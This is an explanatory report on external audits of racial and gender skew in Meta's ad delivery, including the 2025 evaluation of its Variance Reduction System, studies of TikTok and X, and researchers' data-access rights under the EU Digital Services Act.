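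They add that Meta did not disclose the strength of the privacy guarantee, ε, in its public documents or to the auditor. However, Guidehouse wrote in 2024 that Meta's agreement with the Justice Department on the compliance targets defined the privacy parameters, so they may have underestimated what the auditor knew. The public still could not check the parameters. Korolova had recommended differential privacy as a way to open platforms to scrutiny, but Meta's use of it with undisclosed parameters made scrutiny harder.

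### Three gaps in the settlement

Imana and Korolova, both by then at Princeton, carried out the 2025 evaluation with John Heidemann and their Princeton colleague Zeyu Shen. They first asked what a company could do while still meeting every target.

It could show an ad repeatedly to the same people. The targets are based on impressions, not individuals, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero if the baseline is half men and half women. The paper recommends measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

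A company could also exempt its largest advertisers. An ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards coverage as one with a million, and the racial target for 2024 allowed 19% of ads to miss the 10% threshold. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024, which had received 1.3 billion impressions in total. If Meta exempted the 19% of ads with the most impressions, 78.9% of impressions would escape the correction, compared with about 19% if it chose the ads at random. At the 5% threshold, which 39% of ads could miss, exempting the largest 39% would leave out 90.3% of impressions.

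They do not claim that Meta did this, and they used political ads only because the company publishes data on them. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, since coverage in mid-2024 was slightly higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all those with at least 300. But a category that starts at 1,000 impressions could easily hide different results for ads with a million. The researchers suggest setting separate targets for small and large campaigns, which would settle the question.

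Finally, a company could make delivery more equal by showing the ad to fewer people in the better-served group without reaching anyone new in the other. The settlement doesn't require the total audience to stay the same size. The team could test whether this happens in practice.

### Testing the VRS with real ads

The researchers ran each ad twice, once with the VRS and once without. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, so the researchers could not run those without the VRS. Instead, they used ads for other things and declared one copy of each as housing, which should switch the VRS on. An ad for a hair product was likely to skew towards Black women, and one for golf towards white men. Two other ads promoted universities, one promoted insurance and one promoted a financial product.

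Each audience came from North Carolina's voter file and contained 30,000 people, divided equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received an average of about 1,500 impressions. Testing six ads separately for race and gender, three times each, produced 36 pairs.

The VRS did what the settlement required. Racial variance exceeded 10% in all 18 tests without the VRS, and fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 with it. Gender variance had less room to fall because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the VRS.

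The team needed the eligible ratios to calculate these figures, but only Meta knows them. The team estimated the ratios by averaging the delivery of all the ads that ran with the VRS. This method assumes that the VRS works, which makes the VRS more likely to pass. A separate check supports the estimate. Meta had matched more of the white voters on the list to accounts than the Black voters, and more of the women than the men. The matched audience was about 57% white and 55% female, close to the estimated 58% and 55%.

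Switching the VRS on also reduced the number of people an ad reached by an average of 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. When the team looked more closely at the hair-product ad, it found levelling down in four of six comparisons, meaning that fewer people in both groups saw the ad, whether the groups were Black and white users or women and men.

These averages are less certain than the effect on racial variance. The two copies of an ad had to run on different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers may therefore have differed between them, a confounder the team's earlier audits had avoided. The housing label might also affect delivery in ways unrelated to the VRS, and the cost of $20 campaigns may not predict the cost of large ones.

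Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, without committing to the housing targets. The team tested this with the hair-product ad on three audiences. Black users made up 60–65% of the viewers without the VRS, 43–44% when the ad was labelled as housing, and 55–60% when it was labelled as employment or credit. One ad is limited evidence about two categories, but the results were consistent. Imana and colleagues count them as evidence that self-regulation is rarely enough.

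### A cheaper alternative

To test whether fairness required the extra cost, the team compared a single $20 campaign under the VRS with four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Over another 36 comparisons, the four campaigns nearly always reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

The authors do not present this as a finished solution. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, and their results concern reach and cost, not variance. Most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach, and the number of campaigns multiplies as more characteristics are added. But Meta could split budgets for advertisers, using the estimates it already makes for the VRS. The experiment at least shows that the higher cost came from Meta's design, not the settlement's aims. The paper includes no response from Meta.

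The team found that costs rose but could not determine why, because they could not see the bids, the multipliers or the measurements that the VRS acted on. They also could not tell whether Meta was exempting large campaigns. They recommend giving reviewers private access to the outputs of the algorithms that calculate an ad's total value, and cite their own 2022 proposal as a way to do this. Ebadolahi would go further and extend protection to education, insurance and health care, and to characteristics such as disability and national origin.

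### Education ads and errors in estimating race

The two university ads came from *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), an audit by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann. The VRS did not cover education. The team adapted the 2021 method of pairing employers and advertised for-profit colleges, which enrol relatively more Black students, alongside public universities. Meta's algorithm showed the for-profit colleges' ads to relatively more Black users. Such colleges have faced accusations of predatory recruitment, so users could be harmed by seeing an ad as well as by missing one. The team got similar results when they repeated the tests with the locations of Black and white voters swapped, so they skipped that expensive step in 2025.

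All these audits depend on inferring race, and a further paper by the same three authors, *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2025), deals with the errors this causes. Random errors do not simply cancel out. Suppose an auditor correctly identifies a share *a* of Black viewers and wrongly labels a share *b* of other viewers as Black. If the true shares of Black viewers for two ads are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the error rates are the same for both ads, the auditor will observe a gap of

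$$(a-b)(p_1-p_2)$$

With *a* at 80% and *b* at 10%, a real gap of ten percentage points appears as seven, and a small audit may miss it. Inference error therefore makes a finding of no skew less trustworthy than a finding of skew. Imana and colleagues propose a correction for the expected error. They also warn that Meta's reliance on BISG may lead it to underestimate disparities and so count some housing ads as compliant when they are not.

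### External studies of TikTok and X

By 2025 Korolova was making a more qualified case against purely external methods. Her team considered it a strength that the evaluation relied on tools open to any advertiser, because others could repeat the work, and suggested that test ads could improve official reviews. Two 2026 studies in *Nature*, both done without the platform's cooperation, also show that outsiders can still learn a lot.

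Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues ran 323 experiments with dummy accounts on TikTok before the 2024 US presidential election. They trained some accounts on Republican videos and others on Democratic ones, then recorded what TikTok recommended. TikTok showed the Republican accounts more videos that matched their politics, and fewer from the opposing side, than it showed the Democratic accounts. Because the researchers controlled what each account watched, they could rule out differences in users' behaviour as the explanation. They could not tell whether TikTok's system treated the parties differently by design or had learned the pattern from its real users, or whether the videos would change anyone's mind.

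Germain Gauthier and colleagues could measure that on X, which lets users choose between a chronological feed and one ranked by algorithm. They randomly assigned American users to one or the other for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on some political questions, but those who switched away from it did not shift in the other direction. The researchers traced part of this to accounts that people began following under the algorithm and kept following afterwards. Querying a relevance estimator, as Korolova proposes, could not have revealed this effect, because relevance scores don't measure what people come to believe.

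The trial was possible only because X offered a choice of feeds. Facebook doesn't let advertisers turn relevance ranking on or off, so the VRS evaluation had to use mislabelled ads to do this. The X researchers also couldn't tell which signals led the algorithm to promote conservative posts. The two studies support Korolova's narrow claim that outsiders can measure what an algorithm does much more easily than they can find out why, but they count against any broader claim that external methods are exhausted.

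## Access rights in law, 2023 to 2026

The studies of TikTok and X went ahead without either company's cooperation. In the European Union, Article 40 of the DSA now gives researchers a right to two kinds of data from the largest platforms: public data, which anyone can see on the site, and non-public data, which only the company holds. The right to public data has applied since 2023, but researchers had no working procedure for obtaining non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's delegated act came into force.

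| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the researcher | The platform | The national regulator where the platform is established |
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Not needed | Required |
| Location in the EU | Not needed | Not needed in principle |
| Permitted research | Systemic risks in the EU | Systemic risks in the EU, or platforms' measures against them |

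The DSA's list of systemic risks includes harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights, so discrimination in ad delivery should qualify. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* cites the 2019 Facebook audit that Korolova co-wrote as an example of fundamental-rights research that better access could support.

### Applying for non-public data

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one of the first applications, which their team submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams promoted candidates on TikTok before Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, posts that users had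 reported, and the company's internal moderation guidelines.

Applicants have to specify data they have never seen. The delegated act therefore requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, though these need not be complete and do not limit what researchers may request. Researchers in the EU can apply to the regulator in their own country or the one where the platform is established. The Dutch team applied to the Dutch regulator, but its opinion was only advisory. Because TikTok is established in Ireland, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had to make the decision under Irish administrative law.

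The deciding regulator has 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons. Besides the conditions on affiliation, independence, funding and security, it checks that the researchers need the data and have promised to publish their results free of charge. If satisfied, it sends the platform a reasoned request that sets out the data, the terms of access, and its start and end dates.

The Irish regulator rejected the team on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven conditions. The team's members worked full time at universities, but they had not proved that they qualified as researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The regulator also wanted more information on their commercial independence, their security measures, their need for the data, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information.

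Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves. They had written the application like a grant proposal, when the regulator needed a legal file that could withstand a challenge in court, and they had applied before much of the official guidance appeared. They now advise universities to treat an application as their own and to involve their lawyers and their security and data protection staff from the start. Two members of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on this procedure, and the application still fell short on many points, so a group with less experience and no legal support is likely to find it even harder.

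If the regulator had approved the application, TikTok could have objected. Article 40 gives a platform 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. A platform that disagrees with the decision has five working days to propose mediation, which must begin within 20 working days and last no more than 40. The platform pays for the mediation, and the regulator can decline to take part. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands, although either side can go to court at any time. If everyone used all the time allowed, the process would take about eight months, without any extension or lawsuit.

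These rules remove much of the control that Facebook had over the Princeton team in 2021. Commercial interests can justify stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal. The regulator sets those conditions, which may include a non-disclosure agreement. The platform cannot add its own rules on deleting data or restrict the use of standard analytical tools.

National regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects including illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The Commission and the regulators had called the roundtable to help launch the first requests to platforms, which suggests that researchers had not yet received much data through this process.

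### Public data and the fine against X

Platforms screen applicants for public data themselves, so the chances of approval vary greatly between companies. Platforms report their application figures to the EU, and the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, a research project that monitors Article 40, runs a tracker where researchers record the outcomes of their applications. According to conference notes on the blog snurb.info, such records show that X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about the same share.

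In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. €40 million of it was for failing to give researchers access to public data. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision the following month and presented it as proof of European censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the decision's findings on research in detail. Neither Marsh nor Seiling is a neutral observer, since Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which had tried and failed to get data from X, and Seiling coordinates the Collaboratory. But most of what they report comes from X's internal documents and the Commission's reasoning.

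For five months after the obligation took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. It later told the Commission that three employees worked on applications part time. In May 2024, X accepted 4.7% of applications. The data it offered researchers were equivalent to a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, so it is hard to argue that the data were too sensitive to share.

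X gave two main reasons for its refusals. It cited data protection for rejecting researchers outside the EU, and it argued that research had to concern how its systems work, "directly and exclusively" in relation to European risks. The Commission disagreed, saying that studies of how people use a platform also count, as do comparisons with other countries that help explain a risk in Europe. Access must be free, and researchers don't need to belong to an institution or have a European address. The Commission found no breach in the length of time for which X granted access.

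The decision also matters for external audits, because the Commission held that eligible researchers do not have to ask permission before scraping public data and that X may not forbid it in its terms of service. Korolova and her co-authors had listed legal threats over scraping as an obstacle. X can still detect and block a scraper, and the researcher would then have to contact the company and show that they qualify.

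X responded with a plan to speed up its screening, provide data for free and change its terms on scraping. The Board for Digital Services, on which the national regulators sit, judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to have its compliance audited. A month later, on 16 July, the European Commission announced in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that it had accepted the plan after clarifying several points. It gave X six months to carry out the plan before submitting an independent audit.

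Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X promised to stop prohibiting scraping by contract but did not promise to refrain from blocking it. X also promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining "appropriate". They want the auditor to compare the data X supplies with what users see, because checking that X has an application form and a fee waiver would reveal little about the data.

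### What Meta's and TikTok's research tools leave out

Bekavac had already made such a comparison for two other platforms. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026), both from the University of St. Gallen, tested the Meta Content Library and the TikTok Research API, the interfaces through which approved researchers retrieve public data. They set up two sockpuppets, accounts that posed as ordinary users and sought out political content. One scrolled through Instagram's Explore feed before the 2024 US presidential election, and the other through TikTok's For You feed around the German election of February 2025. A program recorded everything the platforms sent to the accounts, including data that never appeared on screen, and collected over 4,000 posts in more than 200 hours. Between March and June 2025, the researchers looked for the same posts through the official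 interfaces.

They report that researchers could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. The Instagram figure needs qualifying. It reflects a rule that limited full access to accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which Meta has since relaxed twice. Bekavac and Mayer calculated how many of the posts each version of the rule would exclude:

| Minimum number of followers | Period | Posts excluded |
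|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Until November 2024 | 49.35% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 to November 2025 | 11.45% |
| 100 | Since November 2025 | 2.47% |

The first figure shows how much a company can hide when it decides for itself what counts as public, but it no longer describes the Content Library. Bekavac and Palmieri repeated that figure in July 2026 without giving the later ones.

On TikTok, posts were probably lost mainly because they were no longer on the platform. By 4 March 2025, 23% were unavailable, almost the same as the share missing from the interface. Only 54% of political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. Some of the unavailable posts had been played more than a million times. The researchers could not tell which ones TikTok had removed and which ones users had deleted or made private. The difference matters because a user who deletes a post may not want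 researchers to keep it. But anyone studying how a platform handled an election would miss many of the most relevant posts.

For the posts that remained, the interfaces omitted most of the data fields. TikTok's interface provided 32 of the 186 fields that its website sends to a browser, according to an earlier comparison from 2023. Meta's provided 100 of the 236 fields that Bekavac and Mayer found for one Instagram post. The companies do not explain the missing fields, and many may be trivial, but judging by their names, some record whether the platform had attached a fact-check, detected AI-generated content or reduced a post's distribution.

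New posts can also take up to two days to appear in TikTok's interface, and posts from new accounts can take up to four days to appear in Meta's. Live streams and Instagram's 24-hour Stories do not appear at all. Meta allows only 1,000 queries a week, which a researcher could use up collecting the comments on a handful of viral posts. The audit used one account per platform, both focused on politics, so it cannot give reliable averages for all users, but these restrictions apply to everyone who uses the interfaces.

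The available records can also be wrong. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) describes an earlier audit that found inaccurate data and missing public videos. TikTok appeared to fix the problem in September 2024, after it had affected research on that year's European elections.

The Commission raised similar concerns in October 2025, when it issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had both breached Article 40(12) because their application procedures were burdensome and their tools left researchers with incomplete or unreliable data. Meta has since settled a part of its case that does not concern researchers' access, by committing to make it easier for users to report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. It has four months to do so, according to the Commission's press release of 30 November 2026, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting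 illegal content*.

Auditors need non-public data to learn which users the algorithm showed each post to, because even a complete archive of public posts would not include that information.

### Korolova's proposal under the DSA

The delegated act comes closer to meeting this need than Article 40(4) did alone. Under it, researchers may request, for example, data on what individual users saw, the data used to personalise recommendations, the targeting and prices of ads, and the results of platforms' own experiments with new features. In the United States, Korolova's team had to infer who saw an ad and could not see the bids. With records like these for European ads, auditors could examine how bids and predicted relevance combined to skew an ad's audience.

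The act does not mention queries to an algorithm, on which the 2022 proposal depends. It describes sending data to researchers, letting them work with it in a secure environment, or using "other access modalities" that the platform sets up. An auditor could argue that this last phrase covers a query interface. But the act also accepts that a platform may be unable to supply data because they do not exist, and a platform could argue that this applies to the scores for a new ad. Researchers therefore have a much better case for scores that a platform has already stored than for scores it would have to calculate. Even the case for stored scores is open to dispute, because the examples and the list of access methods appear in the act's recitals, which guide how regulators and courts interpret it but create no rights alone.

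An auditor might avoid the problem by buying paired ads, as Korolova's team did, and then requesting the platform's stored scores, bids and delivery records for those ads. This would preserve the controlled comparison and could show where in the process the skew arose. But the request could take most of a year and access would end on a fixed date, so this approach would suit a single investigation better than repeated checks on an algorithm that keeps changing.

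The two approaches also protect privacy differently. In the 2022 design, the auditor would see only totals with random noise added. The delegated act relies on security measures such as access logs and isolated computing environments, which the regulator chooses case by case. Under the act, researchers may be able to examine exact records of individual users, but they must meet much stricter security requirements, one of the points on which the Dutch team failed.

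*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* describes meetings at which company representatives proposed alternatives to sharing data directly, such as having platforms test hypotheses that researchers submit. That would give auditors less control than Korolova's design, though both require them to trust that the system they study is the one people normally use. Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election shows the risk. A later independent study found that the published research had not revealed temporary algorithm changes that made Meta's platforms seem better at curbing misinformation than they usually were.

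Researchers at American universities can apply under either route, provided they study risks in the EU. The DSA would not help Korolova investigate job ads in North Carolina, but in principle she could request data on Meta's job ads in Germany. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* that the DSA sets no other geographical limit. An American applicant without a European institution would apply directly to the regulator where the platform is established. If personal data left the EU, the request would also have to provide for a lawful transfer.

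Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* warns that a government could exploit data held by universities under political pressure. The delegated act lets a regulator take more time over an application that might endanger the EU's security, but does not make clear whether the regulator could refuse the application for that reason.

Access to AI chatbots is less settled. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* argued in 2025 that services such as ChatGPT meet the law's criteria because millions of Europeans use them and they could influence elections. It urged the EU to close what it called a regulatory blind spot. Korolova lists evaluating and safeguarding generative AI as one of the four strands of her research.

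PATA would have been the closest counterpart to the DSA for ads shown to Americans. Senators reintroduced it in June 2023, but that version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.
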